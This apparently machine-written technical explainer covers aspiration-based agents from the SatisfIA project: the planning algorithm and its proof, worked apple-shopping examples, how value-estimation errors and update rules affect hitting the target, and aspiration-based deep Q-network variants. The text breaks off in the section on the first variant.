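# Scaling aspiration-based agents from gridworlds to deep reinforcement learning and language models

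## What an aspiration-based agent does, and what it guarantees in a small known world

An aspiration-based agent is a decision-making program that tries to make the expected total of some measured quantity equal a chosen value or fall within a chosen range. For example, if a household robot has to bring home 21 apples, 40 apples would be as far from the target as 2. In most research on artificial agents, the goal is instead to make such a total as large as possible.

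The basic algorithm for aspiration-based agents comes from SatisfIA, a research project with about 15 volunteers that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project began in 2023 with Heitzig and a colleague modifying existing learning algorithms. They soon ran into problems that had more to do with learning than with aspirations, so Heitzig switched to agents that already have a model of the world and use it to plan. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) is a series of posts that collects the results, including the algorithm and the proof that Heitzig wrote up with Simon Dima and Simon Fischer.

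### States, actions, policies and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, each describing everything relevant about the situation at one moment, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode starts in an initial state and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. Some policies also use memory, which an aspiration-based agent needs to carry its current aspiration from step to step.

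In reinforcement learning, the amount by which a step changes the measured quantity is called the reward, and the sum of rewards over one episode is the return. SatisfIA's researchers call these Delta and Total instead, and they do not assume that a higher value of the evaluation metric (the quantity the agent sums up) is better. The metric could be the global mean temperature, a client's body mass or the position of the agent's right thumb. The terms reward and return are fine as long as readers don't assume that a larger return is better.

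Two kinds of value summarize where a policy leads. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected return from s onward if the agent first takes action a. The Bellman equation connects them, with s′ for the next state:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [reward + V(s′)]

In a finite world where no state can recur, one can compute all these values exactly by starting at the terminal states, where V is 0, and working backwards. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses this setting.

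Such a calculation is not possible for larger problems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error which actions bring the highest long-term return. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate values from experience. Representing these values exactly is impractical for many real problems. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) describes the usual solution of looking for a good approximation within a restricted class of functions, such as neural networks. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers.

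### Why anyone would avoid maximizing

People rarely manage to write down everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when they leave something out. In its model, resources are scarce, and a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives the agent an objective that includes only J < L of them. If the agent keeps raising this objective and the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, put the freed resources into an included attribute, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled. Whether the person is worse off overall depends on a further condition about how her preferences relate to the limits on what is feasible.

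SatisfIA's researchers express the same worry through Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An imperfect measure may track what people want well over the ordinary range but diverge from it at the extremes, which is where a maximizer pushes it. The law can still apply to an aspiration-based agent, because an aspiration is also a target, but this agent gains nothing by pushing the metric further once its expected return matches the aspiration.

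The project counts an agent as a maximizer only if its decision algorithm takes an objective function and runs an optimization procedure on it. This definition responds to a standard objection that any agent with coherent choices (one that will not, say, trade in a circle and end up poorer) behaves as if it maximized some utility function, which would make "non-maximizing agent" an empty label. Without the condition about the algorithm, every agent would qualify as a maximizer, since for any output one can afterwards find some function which that output maximizes. A trained network might still carry out such an optimization internally, which is partly why the project wants programmers to write the decision rule by hand rather than have it emerge from training.

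### How an aspiration differs from a satisficing threshold

The word aspiration already has a different meaning in research on satisficing, the practice of accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule for learning from repeated choices. The rule scores an action by how far its results lie above or below an "aspiration level", and gives that gap more weight the more often the agent has chosen the action. This level is a minimum, and exceeding it raises the action's score, whereas an aspiration-based agent tries to meet its aspiration exactly and treats a surplus as an error.

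The difference matters because a satisficer has no reason to stop at the threshold. If the goal is an expected return of at least e, the policy with the highest possible return meets it, and the satisficer may well adopt that policy. Its objective is still one where more counts as better, so Goodhart's law remains a problem. SatisfIA sets satisficing aside for this reason.

Formally, satisficing is the special case in which the aspiration is an interval whose upper end is the highest feasible value. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a satisficer may not remain one under their algorithm, because the algorithm can shrink the interval during the episode, and its upper end may then fall below the maximum still possible.

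### The algorithm step by step

The agent receives an aspiration e for the episode and a world model, which is its own prediction of what each action leads to. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Before acting, it computes an upper and a lower bound for every state and every action. V+(s) and Q+(s, a) are the values under the policy that would maximize the expected return, and V−(s) and Q−(s, a) are the values under the policy that would minimize it. These bounds mark the feasibility intervals. From state s, some policy can reach any expected return between V−(s) and V+(s); after action a, any between Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a).
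2. In state s with aspiration e, it gives each action an aspiration of its own, e(s, a). This is e itself if e lies in the action's feasibility interval, and otherwise the nearest end of that interval.
3. It picks one action, a₋, whose aspiration is at or below e, and one action, a₊, whose aspiration is at or above e. Such a pair always exists if e lies between V−(s) and V+(s).
4. It mixes the two. With probability p = (e − e(s, a₋)) / (e(s, a₊) − e(s, a₋)) it takes a₊, and otherwise a₋. If the two aspirations coincide, any probability will do, and the project uses 1/2.
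5. After the outcome s′, it rescales. It computes the relative aspiration λ = (e(s, a) − Q−(s, a)) / (Q+(s, a) − Q−(s, a)), which says how far up the action's interval the aspiration sat, and takes the same relative position in the new state: e(s′) = V−(s′) + λ · (V+(s′) − V−(s′)). It then returns to step 2 and continues until the episode ends.

Step 2 could also have used rescaling, but that can make the outcome vary more. Suppose the agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. Rescaling would give buying nothing an aspiration of 0.5 and buying an apple an aspiration of 1.5. The agent would then choose between the two actions with equal probability each day, and finish with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the actual rule, both actions keep the aspiration of 1, since 1 lies in both of their intervals. The agent then buys an apple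 on the second day only if it did not buy one on the first, so it always ends up with exactly one.

The maximizing and minimizing policies are reference points, but the agent may end up following one of them. If it takes an action whose interval does not contain e, that action's aspiration is at one end of the interval, λ is 0 or 1, and the agent acts as a pure minimizer or maximizer of the metric for the rest of the episode. The project suggests reducing this extreme behavior by replacing the two policies with more moderate ones. This would narrow the intervals, so the agent could accept fewer aspirations.

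### Shopping for apples

The project's running example is a household robot that goes out for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with x apples in stock it sets the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x). In the worked version, which uses smaller numbers, the robot starts at home and can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while the bus does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples each.

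The feasibility interval at the market is therefore [3, 6], and walking there has the same interval. For the bus, both ends shrink by a third, to [2, 4], because one time in three the robot comes back with nothing. Staying at home always yields 0, so the interval at the start, across all three actions, is [0, 6].

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5. Only the bus's interval contains 2.5, so the bus keeps that aspiration. Walking gets 3, the nearest end of its interval, and staying at home gets 0. Suppose the robot picks staying at home as the lower action and walking as the higher one. It then walks with probability p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6, arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack. Otherwise it stays at home. The expected number of apples is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

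Suppose the robot instead picks the bus as the higher action. The bus has an aspiration of exactly 2.5, so p = 1 and the robot always takes the bus. The relative aspiration is λ = (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1/4. If the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration is 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75, and it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. If the bus is late, the new aspiration is 0. The expected number is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as before.

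If the robot's aspiration is 3.5, the ranges for walking and taking the bus both contain it, so the robot may toss a coin to choose between them. Its aspiration at the market is 3.5 if it walked and 5.25 if it took the bus. The higher figure makes up for the days when the bus is late.

Unusually, the rescaling rule does not use the reward that the agent has just received. Subtracting that reward from the aspiration (the subtraction rule) would be more obvious, and in a world without chance the two rules agree. But the bus ride yields no apples, so subtraction would leave the robot with an aspiration of 2.5 both at the market and back at home after closing time, and 2.5 is not feasible in either place. Rescaling gives the robot a higher aspiration after good luck and a lower one after bad luck. Both are feasible, and they average out to 2.5.

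### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm's expected return equals the initial aspiration if the world model predicts the transitions correctly and the aspiration lies between V−(s₀) and V+(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. This holds whichever actions the agent picks in step 3.

The proof first checks that the aspiration stays feasible. Step 2 places each action's aspiration inside the action's interval, and step 5 places the next aspiration inside the next state's interval, so an agent that starts with a feasible aspiration always has one. The rest is induction backwards from the terminal states. Assume that the algorithm delivers the right expected return from every later state. After an action a, the expected return is then the average over the possible next states of

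reward + V−(s′) + λ · (V+(s′) − V−(s′)).

The agent fixes λ before it sees the outcome, so λ is the same for every next state. The average is therefore (1 − λ) times the average of reward + V−(s′), plus λ times the average of reward + V+(s′). By the Bellman equation, these two averages are Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a), so the sum is (1 − λ) · Q−(s, a) + λ · Q+(s, a), which is e(s, a) by the definition of λ. The expected total reward after each action therefore equals that action's aspiration. Step 4 sets the probability p so that the two action aspirations average to e, so the expected total reward from the state equals the state's aspiration too.

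Four assumptions carry this argument.

- The world model is correct. If the bus in fact arrived in time only half the time, the robot that takes it would still aim for 3.75 apples at the market and would bring home 1.875 on average. The agent must also know which state it is in.
- The world is finite and no state recurs, since otherwise the backward induction has no place to start. This is milder than it sounds, because the model's states include the time, and an agent that returns to the same spot later is in a new state. The project expects the proof to extend to cycles and endless tasks with some extra work.
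- The bounds are exact, in the sense that they satisfy the Bellman equation. They need not be the true extremes. Dima and colleagues show that the values of other fixed reference policies serve as well, provided the aspiration lies between them. Estimates from a neural network satisfy the equation only approximately, and the proof then no longer goes through.
- The aspiration is feasible. No policy can exceed the maximum or undercut the minimum, so this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The agent can check it before the first step. In the satisficing rule that Shinriki and colleagues analyze, a level that is out of reach keeps the agent exploring without ever settling.

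A second theorem covers aspirations that are intervals instead of single numbers. The agent passes on an interval at each step, keeps each action's interval no wider than the state's, and mixes the two actions so that their intervals' midpoints average to the midpoint of the state's interval. The expected return then falls inside the original interval. Dima and colleagues extend the method to several metrics at once.

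### Why the right average can still be a disaster

Both theorems concern an expected value, which is an average over many imagined repetitions. For weekly shopping, this is close to what the household wants, because apples keep and the surpluses and shortfalls roughly cancel over many weeks. When a task happens only once, there are no later results to offset a surplus or shortfall.

The project illustrates this with a much cruder policy. At the start of the episode, the agent computes where the aspiration lies between V−(s₀) and V+(s₀), as a fraction of the distance from V−(s₀). With that probability, it maximizes the metric for the whole episode; otherwise, it minimizes the metric. Under the same assumptions, this policy also makes the expected return exactly equal to the aspiration. But if the task is to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, with global mean temperature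 as the metric, the policy might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature is correct.

The same policy in the apple example brings home either six apples or none. It can stand beside the two runs of the algorithm from above, as all three have an expected return of 2.5:

| How the robot reaches 2.5 | 0 apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Variance |
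|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes staying at home and walking | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Takes the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |
| Maximizes or minimizes throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |

The algorithm's outcomes vary less than the crude policy's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it applies equally to the first and third rows.

Stating the goal as a range doesn't help either. The project's example of a well-posed climate task is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. Read literally, this means actual warming must stay in that range, but the theorem guarantees this only for expected warming. A gamble between an ice age and a hothouse climate with an expected warming of one degree could meet this guarantee.

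One fix is to change the metric so that the agent receives a reward of 1 if the episode ends in an acceptable state and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of an acceptable ending, and an aspiration range from 0.95 to the highest feasible value rules the gamble out. This brings back a satisficing goal, although a rather harmless one if the list of acceptable states is good. The original difficulty also returns, because somebody has to write that list and may leave something out.

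### Using the free choice of actions

The project's main answer is in step 3, which doesn't specify which two actions the agent mixes. A maximization goal is typically met by only one policy or a few equivalent ones. An exact aspiration can be met by far more, since the successful policies form a set with only one dimension fewer than the space of all policies. If the aspiration is a range, the set has the same dimension as the whole space. The agent can search this set for a policy that is also safe by some other standard, and the expected return will still meet the aspiration.

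Such a standard is hard to find. One example is an agent that should come home with fourteen apples after a week, can harvest or eat at most six a day, and should ideally avoid extreme actions. A first criterion favors actions whose aspiration is near the middle of their feasibility interval. An agent that follows it harvests six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and nothing after that. A second criterion favors small changes on each day. An agent that follows this one does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then needs six on each of the last two. Adding the two criteria together gives six apples on the first day, then four, then two, and then one at a time. All three agents reach fourteen, but each takes the most extreme action available at some point. The project attributes this to the criteria scoring one step at a time and ignoring what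 that step makes necessary later.

Dima and colleagues therefore propose criteria that look ahead. One, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world's future from a given state, if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. It is the largest Shannon entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of later states, and the agent can compute it backwards from the end, much as it computes the bounds. An agent that prefers low values avoids states where it could do a great deal of damage. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

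These criteria are also imperfect measures, and an agent that strictly minimized one of them would again be optimizing a flawed objective. Dima and colleagues recommend that the agent only lean toward actions that score well and keep some randomness in its choice. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. The strength of this argument depends on how rare the harmful ways of reaching the aspiration are. Heitzig doubts that they are always rare enough, so he prefers explicit criteria to plain chance. He thinks aspirations may be necessary for safety but does not regard them as a complete plan for it. The criteria also require more of the agent than the theorem does. For example, computing disordering potential requires the transition probabilities, which an agent that has learned only the bounds does not have.

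## How estimation errors become missed targets

A neural network's bounds satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately, so the theorem does not cover them. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), a paper on how learning agents should explore, explains why value estimates can be far from the true values. A flexible enough function would converge to the true values if the agent kept trying every action in every state. But data are finite, and designers deliberately choose less flexible functions so that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

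Repeating the proof with such errors included shows how far they push an aspiration-based agent off its target.

### The proof with the errors left in

From here on, V−, V+, Q− and Q+ stand for the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. The Bellman residual of an estimate is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and each of the two bounds has its own:

b−(s, a) = expected value of [reward + V−(s′)] − Q−(s, a)

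b+(s, a) = expected value of [reward + V+(s′)] − Q+(s, a)

These expectations use the real probabilities of the world, even where the agent's model differs. A positive residual means Q is too low compared with what actually follows.

SatisfIA's proof uses the Bellman equation at one point only, where it replaces the average of reward + V−(s′) with Q−(s, a), and the average of reward + V+(s′) with Q+(s, a). With imperfect estimates, these averages are Q− + b− and Q+ + b+. After action a, the average of the reward plus the next aspiration e(s′) is therefore

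(1 − λ) · (Q− + b−) + λ · (Q+ + b+) = e(s, a) + (1 − λ) · b− + λ · b+.

Without the residuals, this would be e(s, a), as in the original proof. Each step thus adds an error of (1 − λ) · b− + λ · b+. The random choice between two actions adds none, because the agent sets the probability so that their aspirations average to e(s). When one adds up all the steps of an episode, the intermediate aspirations cancel and only the first and the last remain. The last is zero, since nothing more can happen in a terminal state. This leaves

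expected return − e = expected sum over all steps of [(1 − λ) · b− + λ · b+].

The formula is a derivation from the published proof and not itself a published theorem. It holds under three conditions. The values of terminal states must be zero, which a programmer can enforce by hand. The mix of actions must be exact, so the agent must always find one action whose aspiration is at or below e(s) and one whose aspiration is at or above it. And the agent must never clip a state's aspiration, that is, move it to the nearest value that looks feasible. (Clipping an action's aspiration to that action's interval is harmless, because the mix makes up for it.)

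The last condition matters for real programs. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) describes the first learning agents of this kind, developed during an internship under Heitzig. One of Dumas's algorithms clips the state's aspiration to the interval between V− and V+ before it chooses an action. If clipping changes the aspiration, the amount of that change also becomes part of the gap between the target and the result.

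### How small errors add up

Suppose both residuals are 0.01 at every step. Then λ has no effect, and the expected return is 0.5 above the aspiration after 50 steps and 5 above after 500. But residuals of opposite sign cancel. If the residual is 0.01 on half of the steps and −0.01 on the other half, the agent still hits its target on average. Whether the agent hits its target on average therefore depends on the signed average of the residuals, while training usually reduces the squared residual, which discards the sign.

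Since λ lies between 0 and 1, no step can contribute more error to the return than the larger of its two residuals. This holds even when an action's feasibility interval is so narrow that a small error in either bound can move λ almost anywhere in that range.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a closely related result for ordinary value estimates. In its theorem, the error of a value estimate is the discounted sum of the residuals over the states and actions that the policy goes on to visit, where the discount factor γ makes each step count a little less than the one before. Apart from the discounting and the opposite sign convention, this is the formula above for an agent that always follows the upper reference policy (λ = 1).

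Their result also shows that the size of the residuals is a poor guide to the size of the value error. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an average absolute residual of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The worst case is an estimate that is 100 too high in every state. One side of the Bellman equation is then 100 too high and the other is 99 too high, so the residual is only 1.

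Fujimoto and colleagues found the same thing in experiments. They trained networks to predict the returns of fixed policies in five simulated robot tasks. One method minimized the squared residual directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the network to match targets computed from an older copy of itself. With the noisiest training data, the direct method had mean squared residuals between 0.07 and 0.35, but its predictions were off by 43 to 63 percent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had residuals between 35 and 484, but its predictions were off by only 10 to 30 percent. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent will meet its aspiration. Running the agent and averaging the signed residuals over its own episodes is a better test, and also shows at which steps the error arises.

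#### Which states count

The sum in the formula covers only the states that the agent visits with its given aspiration, so a large error in a state it never enters does not affect the sum. Accurate estimates along the paths of the maximizing and minimizing policies therefore help little if the agent spends its time between those paths.

Missing data are especially dangerous because they can hide large value errors. If the data lack even one state and action that the policy can reach, value errors can be arbitrarily large even when every residual on the data is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The data contain the step from the first state to the second but nothing about what happens afterwards. A network can then assign the first state any value and still have zero residual on the data, as long as the value of the second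 state matches. Training V+ only on a maximizer's episodes and V− only on a minimizer's creates this risk for the states and actions that arise under policies between those two extremes.

#### Intervals that come out too wide

Some estimation errors tend to go in one direction. Q-learning estimates the upper value of a state as the highest of its estimated action values, which is likely to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a 1993 result that quantifies this bias. If m actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1) / (m + 1) on average. For four actions, this is 0.6, even though each estimate is correct on average.

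The paper is about maximizers, but an aspiration-based agent also needs to estimate the minimum. By the same arithmetic, the lowest of four such estimates is 0.6 too low, so the agent's feasibility interval is too wide at both ends. If all four actions actually yield the same amount, an agent that aims for the upper end falls short by 0.6, one that aims for the lower end overshoots by 0.6, and one that aims for the middle hits its target. This favors aspirations well inside the interval, at least while the errors at the two ends are of similar size.

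Double Q-learning is the standard remedy for overestimation bias. It keeps two estimates of each action's value, using one to select the best-looking action and the other to evaluate it. The version for deep Q-networks (DQN), which are neural networks trained by Q-learning, uses an older copy of the network to evaluate the action. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this removes only part of the bias.

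#### Bounds that need not be optimal

The formula contains no term for how good the reference policies are, so more moderate ones also work if the agent evaluates them correctly and its available actions can reach their values. The second condition means that V+(s) must not exceed the highest Q+(s, a) among the actions in that state, and V−(s) must not be below the lowest Q−(s, a). Dumas proves his version of the rescaling rule for arbitrary bounds of this kind. A simple policy whose value is easy to estimate may be a better choice than the best policy if the best policy's value is hard to estimate, although the interval will be narrower.

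The reachability condition matters even when the residuals are zero. Suppose the shopping robot knows the bus's true chance of 2/3 but wrongly takes the upper value at the market to be 9 apples instead of 6. It then computes the bus's interval as [2, 6]. Both residuals of the bus ride are still zero, because the robot calculated Q from V with the correct probabilities. With an aspiration of 4.5, the robot might therefore take the bus. Its relative aspiration is (4.5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.625, so at the market it aims for 3 + 0.625 × 6 = 6.75 apples. The error shows up only there, because no mix of actions can deliver more than 6. The robot brings home 4 apples on average, which is less than its aspiration of 4.5.

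### Why a maximizer can live with errors that an aspiration-based agent cannot

A maximizer picks the action with the highest estimated value, so estimation errors affect its choice only when they change which action ranks highest. If every estimate is twice as large as it should be, or 100 too high, the maximizer still picks the same action.

In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) turn this into a method. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, an error can easily reverse their order. In their example, an agent can abstain from cake or eat it, which gives an immediate reward but leads to a permanently bad state half of the time. They set the payoffs so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε. An estimate that is off by ε can then make the agent eat cake every time.

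Bellemare and colleagues address this by changing the learning rule so that it lowers the values of inferior actions. In the example, this widens the gap from ε to ε / (1 − γ/2), which is nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1. They prove that a family of such rules preserves the best policy, even though the values of the inferior actions may not converge. When they replaced DQN's learning rule with one from this family, the agent did significantly better at Atari games.

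The same change would make an aspiration-based agent fail, because it constantly uses actions that a maximizer would reject as inferior. If more apples are better, a maximizer only needs to rank buying one pack below buying two, but a robot that should bring home 3.5 apples needs to estimate correctly that one pack contains three.

Suppose a robot's estimates are all double the true values, so it estimates that the market yields between 6 and 12 apples. With an aspiration of 3.5 apples, it might mix staying at home, which yields 0, with walking to the market, where the lowest estimated yield is 6. It walks with probability 3.5 / 6 and buys one pack. A pack actually contains 3 apples, so the robot brings home 1.75 on average, half its aspiration. A maximizer with the same doubled estimates would walk to the market and buy two packs, as it would with correct ones.

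Dumas writes that DQN only has to put the actions in the right order in each state, whereas aspiration rescaling "demands exact Q values". That requirement is slightly too strict, since residuals that average to zero along the agent's path do no harm. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do, and methods like the one above deliberately sacrifice accurate values to order the actions more reliably.

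### The misjudged bus

The bus ride shows how a wrong probability estimate enters the formula. The bus gets to the market in time with probability 2/3, but suppose the robot estimates 0.9. It then computes a feasibility interval of [0.9 × 3, 0.9 × 6] = [2.7, 5.4] instead of the correct [2, 4].

The robot takes the bus with an aspiration of 3.5. Its relative aspiration is λ = (3.5 − 2.7) / (5.4 − 2.7) ≈ 0.296, so it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 + 0.296 × 3 ≈ 3.89. It then buys a mix of packs that averages 3.89 apples. If the bus came in time on 90 percent of trips, the robot would bring home 3.5 apples on average. The bus actually comes in time on two thirds of trips, so the average is about 2.59.

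The formula gives the same result. The residuals of the bus ride are b− = 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 and b+ = 4 − 5.4 = −1.4. Their λ-weighted sum is 0.704 × (−0.7) + 0.296 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.91. The estimates at the market are correct, so their residuals are zero, and the result is 3.5 − 0.91 = 2.59.

In this example the aspiration at the market is always 3.5 divided by the chance that the robot assigns to the bus. This makes it easy to see what other mistakes would cost:

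| Robot's estimate of the bus's chance | Aspiration at the market | Apples on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.83 | 3.89 |
| 2/3 (correct) | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.8 | 4.38 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 3.89 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.33 |

If the aspiration-based robot overestimates the bus, it gets too few apples, and if it underestimates the bus, it gets too many. A maximizer would make neither mistake, because it would choose to walk at any estimate below 1, and walking is in fact better. The error also wouldn't affect the aspiration-based robot if it happened to walk, since it wouldn't be taking the bus it had misjudged.

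These residuals would be the same whether the error came from a wrong probability in a learned world model or from a value network trained on too many days with light traffic.

### Subtracting the reward instead

Under the subtraction rule, the next aspiration is

e(s′) = e(s) − reward.

Dumas calls this the hard update. With discounting, one also divides the result by γ. The agent still uses its bounds to choose actions, but no longer uses them to pass the aspiration on.

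In every single episode, the rewards then add up to the initial aspiration minus whatever aspiration is left over at the end. Taking averages gives

expected return − e = −(expected aspiration left over at the end).

This holds whether the estimates are good or bad, as long as the agent subtracts from the original aspiration even when it has to clip that aspiration to choose an action. Estimates matter only through the actions the agent picks, and the agent can offset an early mistake later.

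A longer task shows the advantage. Suppose an agent has 50 steps to collect a total of 25 and can order any amount between 0 and 1 at each step. Every delivery is 0.01 larger than the agent estimates. Under the rescaling rule, the agent in effect subtracts the amount it expected, so the surpluses add up and it finishes with 25.5. Under the subtraction rule, it subtracts the amount that arrived and orders a little less next time. If it spreads its orders evenly, only the surplus from the final delivery goes uncorrected, and it finishes with 25.01.

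This depends on the agent still being able to make corrections. If it orders as much as it can from the start, it reaches its target about halfway through. From then on it orders nothing, but if each delivery still contains an unwanted 0.01, it finishes with 25.26.

The subtraction rule can also compensate for luck. Suppose an agent aspires to a total of 2, the first step yields 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent can choose any amount from 0 to 2 at the second step. A rescaling agent aims for 1 at the second step in both cases, since the feasibility interval there is the same, so it ends up with 1 or 3 and meets the aspiration only on average. A subtracting agent takes 2 if the first step yielded 0 and takes 0 if it yielded 2, so it always ends up with 2.

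### When the remainder is out of reach

Even with perfect knowledge of the world, subtraction can leave the agent with an infeasible aspiration, as on the bus ride. An aspiration of 3.5 apples stays at 3.5 after the ride, whether or not the bus is late. If the bus is on time, the robot can meet this aspiration at the market by buying one pack with probability 5/6 and two packs with probability 1/6. If the bus is late, the robot can't get any apples. On average, it brings home 2/3 × 3.5 ≈ 2.33 apples.

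This is the same number in the last row of the table. Subtraction here is equivalent to rescaling while believing that the bus always comes in time. The rescaling robot with the mistaken estimate of 0.9 still does better, because it makes some allowance for the days when it gets nothing.

Dumas gives an example in which the agent knows all the rewards but still exceeds its aspiration of 10 on average. Its first action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, it receives 15, which leaves an aspiration of −5. It cannot get rid of the surplus, so the episode ends with 15. In the other, it receives 1, picks an action that yields the remaining 9, and ends with 10. The average total is 12.5. The leftover aspiration is −5 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages −2.5, which accounts for the excess of 2.5.

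To bring the average down to 10, the agent would have to end the second kind of episode with 5, deliberately missing a target it could have hit exactly to offset the surplus in other episodes. The rescaling rule can produce this behavior. It suits a repeated task like weekly shopping, but for a task that happens once, outcomes of 10 or 15 are better than outcomes of 5 or 15.

The bus ride has the same trade-off. With correct estimates, the rescaling robot averages 3.5 apples, but it does so by bringing home six half of the time. Its average squared distance from 3.5 on a single trip is 7.25, compared with 4.92 for the subtracting robot, even though the subtracting robot's average is wrong.

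### How much randomness the subtraction rule tolerates

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves a bound on how far subtraction can fall short in return-conditioned supervised learning, where a network learns from recorded episodes which action preceded which return, and the user then asks it for a particular return. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the bound's three conditions. The recorded episodes must reach the requested return with at least some fixed probability from every starting state. The world must be nearly deterministic, so that in any state and for any action, the reward and the next state differ from a fixed prediction with probability at most ε. At each step, the requested return must drop by exactly the reward received, which is the subtraction rule.

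Part of the bound on the shortfall is εH², where H is the number of steps. The chance that anything unpredicted happens during the episode is at most εH, and if each step can yield at most 1, a surprise can change the return by at most H. With 50 steps and a surprise once in a thousand steps, this part of the bound is 2.5 out of a maximum return of 50. With a surprise once in a hundred steps, it is 25, which guarantees very little. The bound covers the worst case, and an agent that can correct its course may do much better.

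Rescaling's error comes from the residuals, not from randomness, so an agent with exact estimates can meet its aspiration on average even in a very unpredictable world. Subtraction works better when the estimates are poor but the world is predictable and the agent can make corrections until late in the episode. Subtraction did better in Dumas's experiments with neural networks, which is consistent with this, since his agents began with very inaccurate values.

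The choice of rule also affects how freely the agent can pick actions by safety criteria. Under subtraction, whether the agent meets its aspiration can depend on which action it picks. A robot that walks to the market brings home 3.5 apples on average, and one that takes the bus brings home 2.33, although 3.5 lies within the feasibility interval of both actions. A safety criterion that preferred the bus would therefore leave the household more than one apple short each week.

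## Aspiration-based deep Q-networks and their experiments

In the summer of 2023, Dumas built three aspiration-based versions of the deep Q-network, each meant to fix a problem with the one before. His project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the work as a final-year bachelor's internship and links to his code, which extends Stable Baselines3, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

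### How a deep Q-network learns

Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates Q(s, a) and improves them one step at a time. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward and lands in state s′, it computes a target

y = reward + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ in s′)

and moves Q(s, a) a little toward y. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it tries a random one. This probability normally shrinks as training goes on.

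A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Two additions make training more stable. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar. It also computes y with a target network, an older copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every update.

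This agent is a maximizer because the formula for y takes the highest value. Dumas's versions replace that term and also change how the agent picks its actions.

### The three test tasks

The iterated bandit is the simplest task. The agent picks one of several arms in each of a fixed number of rounds, and each arm gives a fixed reward plus random noise. The agent observes only how many rounds it has played, so its choices affect its rewards but not its next state.

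In the boat race, the agent moves around a small grid. It gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and −1 for any other move. Circling the track is one of the best strategies.

The empty grid is a room with a goal in the far corner. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward only if it reaches the goal in time, and the reward falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 as the agent takes longer. The task is harder than its layout suggests because rewards are so rare.

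Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy earns a return of 1 in every task, and used the library's standard small network. Unless he states otherwise, each result averages ten training runs, with 100 evaluations of each trained agent.

Averaging over training runs can hide errors. If five trained agents earn 0.3 and five earn 0.7, their average matches an aspiration of 0.5 although none of the ten agents meets it. This matters because a user would normally have just one of them. Dumas reports a standard deviation averaged across the runs, which does not show how much the ten agents differ from each other.

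### LRA-DQN: the same relative aspiration at every step

The first version keeps λ fixed for the whole episode. Dumas calls λ the local relative aspiration, hence the name LRA-DQN. In every state, the agent mixes two actions so that the expected value of its choice lies a fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. The learning target uses the same mixture:

y = reward + γ · [lowest Q(s′, a′) + λ · (highest Q(s′, a′) − lowest Q(s′, a′))]

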